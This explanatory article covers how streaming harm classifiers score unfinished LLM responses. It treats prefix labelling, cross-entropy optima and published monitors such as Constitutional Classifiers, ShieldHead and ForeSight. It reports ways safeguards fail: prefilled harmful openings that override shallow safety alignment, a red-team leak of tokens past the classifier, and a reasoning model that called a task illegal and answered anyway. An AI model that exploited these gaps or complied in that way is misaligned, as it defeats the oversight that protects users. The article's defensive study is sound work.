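# Training harm classifiers on unfinished responses so that dangerous output can be stopped early

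## How a streamed response is checked for harm

A large language model generates its response one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a word, and each one depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it. Most chat products stream the response, showing each token as soon as the model generates it, so a reader can start reading before the response is finished. At any moment, the reader has a prefix, which is the part of the response generated so far.

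Providers commonly pair the model with a harm classifier, a second model (or an attachment to the first) that scores text for harmful content. Checking the user's prompt prevents only some harmful responses. Others come from requests that look acceptable on their own, as Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) point out in *HaloGuard 2.0*. A conversation can escalate slowly, a role-play can drift into harmful content, and a web page that the model consults can contain hidden instructions. The response therefore needs a check as well, but a classifier that waits for the last token scores text the user has already read. A streaming classifier scores the response after each new token or group of tokens, so the response can be stopped partway. To do this well, it needs training on prefixes (the unfinished responses), and researchers disagree about how to label them.

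The following invented example recurs throughout. A user asks why some pesticides are more poisonous to people than others, and the answer has eight sentences. Sentence 1 states that toxicity varies widely between products, sentence 2 explains how regulators grade it, sentence 3 describes the signs of exposure, and sentence 4 turns to how the most toxic compounds differ from those on sale. Sentences 5 to 8 give a prohibited procedure. The onset, the point where harmful content begins, is therefore the start of sentence 5. Lenin and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a harmless question about pesticide toxicity leads, several paragraphs in, to a synthesis route.

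### Holding back, withdrawing, cutting off

A provider can hold the response back until a classifier has checked it, show it and withdraw it later if the classifier flags it, or score it as it appears and cut it off if it is flagged. The choice determines how long the user waits and how much harmful text the user can see.

Holding back the whole response is safest for the user in the example, who never sees sentence 5. It also allows the check to be done by a full-response classifier, which is trained on finished responses and meant for them. However, the user waits longer for any text to appear. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a small timing test with 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The mean time to the first token was 3.68 without streaming and 0.55 with it, evidently in seconds, and the slowest unstreamed request took 7.42. The streamed runs showed text before checking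 it, so the lower mean includes no wait for a verdict.

Many services instead hold back one chunk of text at a time. Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a guide to the company's Azure OpenAI service, describes this as the default. Text collects in a buffer, the filter checks it, and the user receives the chunk if it passes. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same default for Amazon's Bedrock service. The text then arrives in chunks, each delayed by the time a scan takes. Although the user sees only text that has passed a check, the classifier still has to judge an unfinished response. It must reach a verdict on sentence 5 without having seen sentences 6 to 8.

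Both companies also offer the opposite arrangement, in which text is sent immediately and filtered afterwards. Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending content and recommends that the application then redact what it has displayed. An eight-sentence answer may be about that long, so the user in the example could read or copy the whole procedure before it was redacted. When Microsoft (2023) introduced the option, it acknowledged that some harmful text might get through and restricted the feature to approved customers. According to the current guide, it is now open to all customers. On Bedrock, AWS blocks the chunks that follow a detection and leaves any removal of earlier text to the application. The default in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* is similar. It sends the user 200 tokens, then checks them and ends the stream if it finds a violation.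 Changing one setting puts the check first, but the user then waits before every chunk.

A monitor that can cut off the stream judges text within a few tokens of its being displayed. Li, Sheng and colleagues, in *From Judgment to Interference*, built one that runs in parallel with the generating model, and Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did the same for Anthropic's Claude models. Scoring adds little or no delay, because the user waits only when the classifier runs slower than the generator. Lenin and colleagues report that their small classifier takes 0.37 milliseconds per token per stream when one H100 graphics processor monitors 64 responses. Sharma and colleagues report that serving Claude takes 23.7% more computation with classifiers on both the prompt and the response.

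Stopping a stream early still allows some leakage, the harmful text that reaches the user before the stream stops. If the classifier needs all of sentence 5 to recognise the procedure, the user has already read sentence 5. Engineering faults can add to the leakage. In the red-teaming contest that Sharma and colleagues ran, one report seemed to show that the defence had been completely broken, until they found that a deployment fault had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the response.

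A short buffer can keep even a single harmful sentence from reaching the user. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds back one sentence and checks it while the model generates the next. In a simulation with responses averaging 160 tokens in 16 chunks and a classifier that took 36 milliseconds per check, pausing generation for each check added 576 milliseconds in total. Overlapping the checks with generation added only 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second, because the model took longer to write a chunk than the classifier took to check one. At 320 tokens per second, checks no longer finished before the next chunk was written, and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. These totals measure the delay at the end of the response. They don't include the wait for the first chunk to be completed before any text appears, which is half a second at 20 tokens per second.

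### One pass for every prefix

Scoring a response after every token takes a lot of computation if the classifier has to reprocess the whole prefix each time. The hidden states of most language models make this unnecessary. A hidden state is a list of numbers that the model computes for each token from that token and the ones before it. The hidden state at token 40 is therefore the same whether the response ends there or continues to token 400, so a classifier can use it as a summary of the 40-token prefix.

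To turn such a model into a streaming classifier, its builders attach a small linear layer that converts each hidden state $h_t$ into a score:

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, use a layer of this kind, as do Sharma and colleagues. One run through a 400-token response gives 400 scores, one for each prefix. Training compares every score with a label $y_t$ for its prefix and adds up the errors:

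$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[-y_t \log p_t - (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

The term in brackets, the binary cross-entropy, is near zero when the score agrees with the label and grows steeply as the score approaches the opposite label. A classifier trained only on whole responses would keep only the last term, $t = T$. Training it would still require computing all the hidden states, which is nearly all of the computation. The other 399 terms add 399 applications of a very small layer and their share of the gradient calculation. Training on every prefix therefore takes little more computation than training on whole responses, if the labels are already available. Producing the labels can take the most effort when they differ from one prefix to the next.

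The same property lets the deployed classifier store its intermediate results for earlier tokens and process only the new one. Sharma and colleagues give this caching as a reason for their design.

The alternative is to rerun a full-response classifier on each longer fragment. Li and colleagues describe two commercial tools that work this way, from ProtectAI and GuardrailsAI, and object that each step encodes the same text again. Without caching, checking a 160-token response after every token means processing 1 + 2 + … + 160 = 12,880 tokens, compared with 160 for a single pass. Checking after every tenth token reduces the total to 1,360, still more than eight times as many as the single pass. Caching does not solve this for classifiers of the BERT family, because they process text in both directions and each new token changes the hidden states of all the earlier ones.

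Some systems limit the repetition by checking only the newest tokens and a short stretch before them. In NVIDIA's default configuration, the second check covers tokens 151 to 400, which are 200 new tokens and the 50 before them. The compute per check stays fixed however long the response grows. But the classifier no longer receives the whole prefix, so a dangerous step in a procedure can seem harmless if the sentence naming what the procedure makes falls outside the checked text.

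Re-running has a further drawback besides cost: a classifier trained on whole responses meets fragments unlike anything in its training data.

### Counting the mistakes

A score is not yet a decision. A stopping rule turns the series of scores into one, and the simplest rule sets a threshold, say 0.8, and cuts the stream at the first score that reaches it. Suppose that a classifier with such a rule watches 1,000 responses, with these invented results:

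| | Stopped | Ran to the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless (900) | 45 | 855 |

The 45 false alarms are responses that were harmless and would have stayed harmless if finished. The 20 misses are harmful responses that the classifier did not stop. Precision is the share of stopped responses that were harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of harmful responses that the classifier stopped, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that it stopped, here 45 of 900, or 5%. F1, $2PR/(P+R)$, combines precision and recall into one number that is low if either of them is low. Here it is 71%.

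Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful output through. Leaning too far towards caution can cause many false alarms. The first system that Sharma and colleagues tested, which they had tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version covering the same subject matter had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. Better training data and new thresholds both contributed to the improvement.

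Published F1 figures need careful reading because "macro F1", an average of several F1 values, has more than one meaning. Li and colleagues average the F1 for detecting harmful responses with the F1 for detecting harmless ones. The classifier in the table scores 84% by that method, since harmless responses are numerous and mostly easy to classify. Lenin and colleagues instead average the F1 for harmful responses over six benchmarks.

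Precision and F1 also depend on how common harm is in the test data. About 44% of the responses in Li and colleagues' dataset are harmful, but real traffic is likely to contain far less harm. If one response in a thousand were harmful, and the recall and false-alarm rate of the classifier in the table stayed the same, its precision would be about 1.6%, and it would cut off about sixty harmless responses for each harmful one. The false-alarm rate is therefore more useful than precision or F1 to a provider deciding whether to deploy a classifier.

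Streaming makes a low false-alarm rate harder to achieve, since a harmless response has to pass every check. Yu and colleagues therefore count a safe response as a false positive if any of its prefixes is flagged. With 16 checks and a 1% chance of error at each, a harmless response would have a 15% chance of being cut off if the errors were independent. Neighbouring prefixes share most of their text, so the real risk is probably lower, but it can still be well above 1%.

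None of these measures records when the classifier stopped the response. If it stops the pesticide answer at the end of sentence 8, recall counts that as a success, even though the user already has the entire procedure. Some evaluations therefore also measure timing. Yu and colleagues, for example, report the share of harmful responses detected within the first one, two, four and six sentences. Recall also counts a stop after sentence 2 as a success, when the user has seen nothing harmful yet. Whether the classifier was right to flag those two sentences depends on what label they should have had.

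### Three sets of labels for one response

The pesticide answer has eight prefixes that end at a sentence boundary, from sentence 1 alone to the full response. A label of 1 means harmful and 0 means harmless. The finished-response label gives every prefix the label of the full response. The onset label changes from 0 to 1 where harmful content begins. The forecast target is the estimated probability that a response continued from a given prefix will be harmful. Both the answer and the forecast values here are invented.

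| Prefix ends at sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finished-response label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Onset label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forecast target | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row stands for a view whose case comes below.

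## What the opening of a response reveals about its ending

In the table's last row, the forecast target after sentence 1 is 0.10, even though the response goes on to give a prohibited procedure. This is correct because a language model usually picks each token at random, with more likely tokens chosen more often, so the same first sentence can lead to many different responses. In the example, one in ten of those responses ends in harm. A classifier that has received only sentence 1 cannot determine which one will follow, so its best forecast is 0.10.

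### The lowest error a prefix allows

Let $Y$ be 1 if the finished response is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. After $t$ tokens, the best possible score is the probability

$$p_t = P(Y = 1 \mid \text{prompt and first } t \text{ tokens})$$

This follows from the cross-entropy loss. Suppose that a share $p$ of the responses continuing from some prefix end harmful, and that a classifier gives the prefix the score $q$. With finished-response labels, its average loss over those responses is

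$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

The derivative with respect to $q$ is $(q-p)/(q(1-q))$, which is negative below $p$ and positive above it. The loss is therefore lowest at $q = p$.

A yes-or-no verdict on the ending will sometimes be wrong even with the best score. Calling all these responses harmless is wrong for a share $p$ of them, and calling them all harmful is wrong for a share $1-p$. The better verdict is wrong for whichever share is smaller. Averaged over all prefixes of length $t$, the unavoidable error is

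$$E_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\min(p_t,\,1-p_t)\big]$$

A larger classifier or more training data can bring the error down towards $E_t$ but not below it.

Suppose 100 responses share an opening and 30 of them end up harmful. Twenty tokens later, 40 have continued one way and 60 another.

| | Responses | End harmful | Best verdict | Errors |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| At the shared opening | 100 | 30 | harmless | 30 |
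| 20 tokens later, group of 40 | 40 | 27 | harmful | 13 |
| 20 tokens later, group of 60 | 60 | 3 | harmless | 3 |

The error falls from 30 to 16. More text can never raise it, because anyone judging the longer prefix could ignore the new tokens and repeat the earlier verdict, making the same number of errors. In symbols, $p_t$ is the average of the values that $p_{t+1}$ can take, and $\min(p, 1-p)$ is concave. The average of a concave function is never above its value at the average, so $E_{t+1} \le E_t$.

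The error can stay the same, though, even when the scores become more informative. If the 100 responses had split into two groups of 50, with 20 and 10 harmful endings, "harmless" would still be the best verdict for both groups and would still be wrong 30 times. But the groups would have different scores, 0.4 and 0.2, and a provider willing to stop responses with less than an even chance of harm could use the difference.

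The guarantee covers the average over all responses, so the error rate can still rise within a group. In the group of 40, the best verdict is wrong for 32.5% of responses, slightly more than the 30% at the shared opening. The guarantee also covers only the best possible verdict. A real classifier can get worse as the text grows, for instance if its training data contained only short fragments.

This limit exists because the model samples tokens randomly. If it always output the most likely token, the prompt would determine the whole response, and $p_t$ would be 0 or 1 from the start. Even then, finding out which value it is could take as much computation as generating the response.

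### What the prompt settles

The prompt gives some evidence about the ending before the response begins. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on WildGuardTrain, a public dataset of prompts and responses. Of the dataset's 21,302 unsafe prompts with a response, 8,356 (39%) have an unsafe response, compared with only 27 (0.2%) of its 16,674 safe prompts with a response. The prompt's label therefore changes the probability of harm a great deal. But because both shares are below half, a classifier that used only this label would make the fewest errors by calling every response harmless. It would make 8,383 errors, the same number as without the label.

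A prompt's wording is more informative than its label, but four classifiers in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) did better when they also had the response. Their F1 rose from between 0.53 and 0.54 with the prompt alone to between 0.65 and 0.70 with the prompt and full response, and most of the gain came early in the response.

For many prompts, randomness in sampling can change how the response ends. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 876 harmful prompts under 20 sampling configurations, which varied the random seed and the temperature (how much chance enters the choice of tokens). For 32% of the prompts, the outcome changed at least once between refusing, partly complying and complying. Some of these changes may come from the model that judged the outcomes, since the figure was 27.3% with a different judge.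 For about two-thirds of the prompts, the outcome was the same every time, so the prompt can nearly settle the ending in most cases.

### Refusals, agreement and announced plans

The first few tokens often show whether the model is refusing. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two models trained to refuse such requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

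They then tested how much such an opening constrains what follows, using the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training. With no prescribed opening, the model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. When they made it start with "I apologize", the rate fell to 14.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%.

Qi and colleagues also compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained models with those of their base versions, and found that the two differed mainly over the first few tokens. They call this shallow safety alignment. It leaves a model vulnerable once a response has started badly. When they supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. An opening that complies with a harmful request is therefore strong evidence that the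 rest of the response will be harmful.

*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) attributes the shallowness to three causes. People put refusals at the start of an answer, so refusals also come first in the training examples. Common training methods penalise large departures from the original model, which favours changing only a few tokens. And early tokens influence the rest of the response, so changing them is enough.

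Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. After "I cannot fulfill", even a base model predicts the rest of a refusal with some confidence, and training barely changes what a model already predicts. If the base model gives the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its predicted probabilities is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the parameters affect the model's raw outputs. Training therefore acts mostly on the tokens that begin the refusal. When they measured two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions, but only to around 0.5, so the theorem's assumption that it is close to 1 holds only loosely.

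Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage within a refusal can turn the rest of the response harmful, even when the response has been refusing at length. A classifier that stopped checking after "I cannot" would miss such a response.

Newer training methods change how much the first tokens determine the rest of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly safety training suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers at each position. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with training in stages. A model trained in stages may be more likely to break off a harmful answer it has begun, which would make a compliant opening weaker evidence of harm. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request and a decision before the response. Its training affects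 the whole assessment, and the decision largely determines what follows, so the decision would be a better early signal than the first words of the response.

The probability of a refusal can also be informative before the model has written anything. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, compare how likely the model is to open with a set of refusals $\mathcal{R}$ and with a set of agreeing phrases $\mathcal{A}$. For a prompt $x$ the score is

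$$s(x) = \ell_{\mathcal{R}}(x) - \ell_{\mathcal{A}}(x)$$

where each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. Averaged over five datasets, this detected harmful prompts with an F1 between 78.6 and 86.1, depending on the model. But a high score means that the model will probably refuse. It marks a dangerous request and, at the same time, a response that is likely to be safe, so it would be misleading as a forecast of harmful output.

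An opening that agrees to help is harder to interpret than a refusal, because answers to harmless questions also begin that way. Whether "Sure, here is a detailed guide" is reassuring or alarming depends on whether the question was about bread or bombs. The phrase also indicates the response's format, and a procedure is more likely to follow an opening that promises numbered steps. In the pesticide answer, sentence 4 is the first that suggests what the rest of the response will contain.

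A stated plan can also mislead. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tests whether it can be used to predict if the answer to a harmful prompt will be safe. In one example, the model noted that the task was illegal and then gave the instructions anyway. On prompts from the StrongReject benchmark, GPT-4.1-nano reached an F1 of 52.1 from the text of the reasoning, while a linear classifier on the reasoning model's hidden states reached 69.1. The models tested had lost some of their safety training when developers fine-tuned them for reasoning, so the mismatch between plan and answer may be smaller in other models.

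### Reading the generating model's hidden states

For a known model, hidden states contain no information about the ending that the text lacks, because the model computes them from the prompt and the prefix alone, so they cannot lower $E_t$. They may still make the ending easier for a small classifier to predict than the words do, because they hold the results of computation the model has already done to choose its next tokens.

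ShieldHead was an early version of this idea for streaming. Xuan and colleagues attached a small neural network to the last layer of the chat model, where it scores the text so far at every token. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 48 milliseconds to generate a token, and the network adds 0.4. Training first gives each token the label of the whole text, then shifts that label towards "safe" or "unsafe" depending on which class's typical hidden state is closer to the token's own. Without this adjustment, average F1 on responses fell from 81.7 to 79.7.

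Most of ShieldHead's tests used finished text. To test it on individual tokens, Xuan and colleagues had two people label the 2,694 tokens of 30 prompt–response pairs according to where harm began. ShieldHead reached an F1 of 84.7%, but flagging every token would have scored 78.6%, since 1,745 of them were unsafe. The test also measured whether ShieldHead detected harm that had already begun, which is easier than predicting it.

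*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests how well hidden states predict a response's ending after a single token. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B respond in full to prompts from five safety benchmarks. Three larger language models then judged each finished response without its prompt, and the researchers kept only the responses on which all three agreed. This removed about a quarter of Llama's responses and 13% of Qwen's, probably including many of the hardest cases.

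The detector starts with the hidden states of many layers just after the first token. For Llama on one benchmark, these came to 92,160 numbers per response. For each layer, a linear classifier with a penalty on its weights identifies the numbers most useful for predicting the label. The method keeps those, groups the ones that rise and fall together across the training prompts, and averages each group. A small neural network then calculates the probability of a harmful response from the resulting 648 numbers.

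ForeSight averaged an F1 of 73.1 on Llama and 76.7 on Qwen, and had the highest F1 in nine of the ten pairings of model and benchmark. The methods it was compared with included the three judge models and two ready-made safety classifiers, which were given the first ten tokens of the response, and RoBERTa, a small text classifier trained on the same ten tokens. They also included Latent Guard, which uses first-token hidden states without ForeSight's selection and grouping, and whose reported average F1 was 62.6 on Llama and 48.5 on Qwen.

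ForeSight's lead over Latent Guard on Qwen falls from 28 F1 points to 5 when both scores average the harmful and harmless classes. The published F1 and accuracy figures are consistent with each other only if ForeSight's F1 was calculated that way and Latent Guard's covers the harmful class alone. Averaging both classes raises Latent Guard's Qwen F1 to about 72. On Llama the lead stays at about 11 points. Some of the Qwen scores also rest on very few cases. The judges agreed on only nine harmful responses in HarmEval and nine in CatQA, which leaves one or two from each for testing. ForeSight's F1 of 83.1 on HarmEval corresponds to a single mistake among 94 responses.

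The results also do not establish that hidden states after one token are more informative than ten tokens of text. On six of the ten test sets, RoBERTa's scores are exactly those of a classifier that never flags anything, so it had apparently learned nothing useful from the text. The judge models may also have been at a disadvantage. The paper lists the prompt among their inputs, but the printed instruction describes the input as only the response prefix and tells them to prefer "harmless" if the prefix is ambiguous.

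ForeSight also performed worse on unfamiliar data. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, its F1 averaged about 52 on Llama and 63 on Qwen. It sometimes raised a false alarm when a dangerous prompt received a safe answer, and it missed some harmful responses that came with disclaimers or followed a role-play prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the signal influences the ending or merely accompanies it. They kept the first token fixed, shifted the hidden state away from the direction their classifier associates with harm, and let the model continue. The share of harmful responses fell from 79.3% to 70.0%. A shift in a random direction lowered it to 74.4%, so only about half of the reduction is specific to the classifier's direction.

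In Chan and colleagues' study, the F1 of the linear classifier rose from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Classifiers trained only on complete chains of thought predicted the final answer from partial ones better than classifiers trained for that purpose. They interpret this to mean that the model's position often forms early and that later reasoning elaborates it. Reliable prediction still required about half of the reasoning.

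Another approach is to predict the answer's hidden states. *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) describes models that predict the average of these states before the first answer token. Behaviour classifiers trained on real answers can then score the prediction. In all four groups of behaviours tested, this worked better than predicting behaviour directly from the prompt's hidden states, though some gains were small. The evaluation used four answers to each prompt and gave all four the same score, because the prediction was made before any of them began. When only some of the four show the behaviour, this causes errors that a better prediction cannot remove.

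### A detector for one model

A classifier that reads hidden states works only with the model it was built for. Models differ in what each number in the hidden state means, and often in how many numbers there are, so a provider that replaces its chat model must train the detector again. This takes little compute for an 8-billion-parameter model. Xuan and colleagues trained ShieldHead in under an hour on four A100 graphics processors. But the quality of the detector can vary with the model. On one benchmark of responses, ShieldHead's F1 was 88.5 with Gemma2-9B and 76.7 with Llama3.1-8B. ForeSight's labels also have to come from the target model's own finished responses, so retraining it requires generating and judging a new set. An outside company that reaches a model only through an API usually cannot obtain hidden states.

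A text classifier can check the output of any model, but the probability it is meant to estimate depends on which model is writing. On the 550 HarmEval prompts, Llama produced 159 responses that were unanimously judged harmful, and Qwen produced nine. A risk score that is accurate for one model after a given prompt and opening could be far too high or too low for another.

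## The view that every prefix should carry the finished response's label

Finished-response labelling gives a 1 to even the first prefix of the pesticide answer, although it states only that toxicity varies between products. The label is false as a description of that sentence, but it correctly records that one response beginning with it turned out to be harmful. A classifier trained on many such labels can estimate how often that beginning leads to harm.

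Labels of this kind can teach a classifier to look ahead. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained classifiers on unfinished texts, each labelled by whether the complete text had a chosen property, and used the scores to steer a language model's choice of next word towards that property. In one test, the model had to complete a couplet with a line that kept the metre, rhymed with the first line and ended a sentence. When the first line ended in "fear", the model could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell on the tenth and last syllable. A check on whether the line rhymed so far would not have favoured "pretty". Over 154 first lines from Shakespeare's sonnets, 44% of the completions met all three conditions, compared with 21% for a model fine-tuned on the task and none for the original model. Two of the three classifiers also received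 the number of syllables left, which is help that a harm classifier lacks.

### One judgement per response

Finished-response labels require little annotation. One judgement on a 400-token response supplies 400 training targets, and public datasets such as WildGuardTrain already contain such judgements. Onset labels require a person or a program to find where the harm begins. Kavumba and colleagues, who favour forecasting, object that onset labels are expensive, depend on the procedure that produced them, and are tied to one model's tokenization. Their own forecast targets don't require locating an onset, but they sampled 16 continuations for each prefix they labelled this way.

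Annotators can also disagree about the onset. If sentence 5 of the pesticide answer only listed equipment, one annotator might put the onset there and another at sentence 6, though both would call the finished answer harmful.

A developer who translates or paraphrases a harmful response can also keep its finished-response label, because the new version is still harmful. If the label instead marked the harm as starting at token 120, the developer would have to find the starting point again, since the translation may reach the same content at token 90 or 150. This matters for any method that creates much of its training data by rewriting.

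### From written rules to a streaming classifier

The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built at Anthropic in January 2025 is the best-documented example. Its training data starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing harmful and harmless content. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless list includes school chemistry and common medicines. It also includes requests that are harmful in other ways, such as forging an identity document, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content. To cover a new danger, a developer rewrites the rules and generates new data.

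A language model not trained to refuse writes queries for each category, then both harmful and harmless outputs for each query. Another model removes any refusals. Sharma and colleagues then multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, varying the instructions given to the model and adding known jailbreak techniques (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), singly or in combination. They also add harmless text collected from contractors.

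Adding the synthetic harmless data improved robustness by over 40% when the contractors' pool was already present. Leaving out any one of its three parts (harmless chemistry, harmless text on other subjects, and harmful text unrelated to chemistry) made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier.

The classifier is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku fine-tuned with a linear value head, the small layer that turns each hidden state into a score. Sharma and colleagues started from a version of Haiku that had only been pretrained. Versions further trained as assistants did worse, probably because they had already learned a broader notion of harm than the constitution's. A classifier that wrote its verdict as the next token was more accurate, though the gap was smaller for outputs than for prompts, but they chose the value head because it made streaming simpler. The classifier scores the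 response without the prompt, and the system stops the stream when a score passes a threshold.

### The loss, term by term

For a response of $T$ tokens $x_{1:T}$ with finished-response label $y$, let $q_t$ be the classifier's score after $t$ tokens. The training loss is

$$L = \lambda\,L_{\text{next}}(x_{1:T}) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[-y\log q_t-(1-y)\log(1-q_t)\big]$$

The sum is the binary cross-entropy from the first section, with the same $y$ at every position.

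The term $L_{\text{next}}$ is the ordinary loss for training a language model. It is large when the model gives a low probability to the tokens that actually come next, and it does not depend on the harm label. Sharma and colleagues include it as regularisation, to limit overfitting. Without it, fine-tuning could make the model lose general knowledge of language and learn quirks of the synthetic data instead. The constant $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes a similar design for judging solutions, with a small head that gives a score at every token and a language-modelling loss added at equal weight.

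The pesticide answer shows how strongly the cross-entropy acts on early text. Suppose the classifier gives one score per sentence, and its scores equal the invented forecasts in the earlier table: 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.50, 0.95, and 1 for the last three sentences. Every sentence is labelled 1, so a sentence with score $q$ adds $-\log q$ to the loss. The first five sentences add 2.30, 2.30, 1.90, 0.69 and 0.05, and the last three add nothing, for a total of 7.25 (summed before rounding). Over 99% of this comes from the first four sentences, which are harmless, and training on this response alone would push their scores towards 1.

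Harmless responses with the same opening push the score down. In the example, nine of every ten responses that begin with sentence 1 stay harmless, and each adds $-\log(1-q)$ to the loss at that point. The table gives the combined loss for several possible scores.

| Score after sentence 1 | Loss from one harmful response | Loss from nine harmless responses | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.46 | 3.46 |
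| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.95 | 3.25 |
| 0.20 | 1.61 | 2.01 | 3.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 6.24 | 6.93 |

The total is lowest at 0.10, the true share of harmful endings, although no prefix in the data ever had the label 0.10.

### Why the best score is a probability

As the previous section showed, the cross-entropy for a single prefix is lowest when the score equals the share of harmful endings. A sufficiently flexible classifier can choose each prefix's score separately, so it can reach this minimum at every prefix at once. If $H(s)$ harmful responses and $B(s)$ harmless ones in the training set begin with the prefix $s$, the best score for $s$ is

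$$q(s)=\frac{H(s)}{H(s)+B(s)}$$

As the training set grows, this share approaches $P_{\text{train}}(Y=1\mid s)$, the probability of a harmful ending given the prefix, under the training data's mix of continuations. If the classifier also receives the prompt, $s$ is the prompt and prefix together.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) prove a related result for squared error in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. They show that training a classifier to predict the final outcome from every prefix leads to a stationary point of the loss that compares each score with the true expected outcome. The theorem requires the training responses to be sampled from the model whose continuations the classifier is meant to score.

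Sharma and colleagues' data does not meet that requirement. A different version of the model wrote the responses and was instructed to produce both harmful and harmless ones, so the scores don't predict what the guarded model will do. The difference in the proportion of harmful responses can by itself make the scores far too high. If a prefix is 20 times as common among harmful responses as among harmless ones, its best score is about 0.95 when half of the training data is harmful. If one real response in a thousand is harmful, the probability that the same prefix leads to a harmful response is about 0.02.

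A wrong proportion of harmful responses in the training data is fairly easy to correct, because it changes the scores without changing their order. A provider can move the threshold until the false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations is acceptable, as Sharma and colleagues did. Moving the threshold can't correct for differences between the kinds of responses in the training data and those in real use. For example, if harmless answers about pesticides are common in real use but rare in the training data, their prefixes will rank too high whatever the threshold.

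The proof also assumes that each prefix occurs many times. Beyond the first few words, most prefixes occur in only one training response, so $q(s)$ is exactly 0 or 1, and a classifier can reach the lowest loss by memorising. To give sentence 1 a score near 0.10, it has to treat similar openings alike, which is more likely with large, varied training data. Sharma and colleagues also deliberately depart from the proof by gradually replacing each score, during training, with the highest score so far. That maximum cannot fall as the response continues, although a true probability of harm sometimes would.

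### The objection about neutral openings

Kavumba and colleagues object that finished-response labels mark words such as "I", "The" and "This" as unsafe whenever they begin an unsafe response. The labels do this, but the classifier's score for "The" depends on all the responses that begin with it. If 2% of them are harmful, the best score is 0.02.

That reply works easily for a classifier that reads only the response, like Sharma and colleagues'. Its score for "The" averages over every prompt in the training set, and a pool of ordinary harmless text contains plenty of responses that start this way. A classifier that also reads the prompt can distinguish "The" after a question about bread from "The" after a question about poisons, so harmless answers about bread don't lower its score for the second. To lower that score, the training data must contain harmless responses with the same opening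 to the same prompt or very similar ones.

Refusals do not fill this gap. Suppose that the training set has 50 responses to the pesticide question, of which 20 open with "The" and turn harmful while 30 open with "I cannot". The refusals lower the share of harmful responses to 40%, but every response that opens with "The" is still harmful, so the best score for that opening is 1. This score would be right for a model that always either refuses or gives the procedure, but it would cause a false alarm at the first word for a model that often explains pesticide toxicity without giving a procedure.

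Sharma and colleagues' recipe supplies some of the missing examples, because it produces harmful and harmless outputs for each query and removes refusals. The harmless outputs help here only if they begin like the harmful ones. The problem is worse in ordinary datasets, where Lenin and colleagues report that nearly every harmful response is harmful from its first token. Finished-response labels and onset labels are then almost identical, and a classifier trained on either sees few responses that start harmless and become harmful.

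Sampling many responses to each prompt would provide that practice. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* describes sampling 100 solutions per problem, so a problem that the model solves only some of the time contributes both correct and incorrect solutions. Doing the same for harm would mean generating and judging 100 responses for every prompt. Each judgement would still cover a whole response, but labelling would no longer take so little work.

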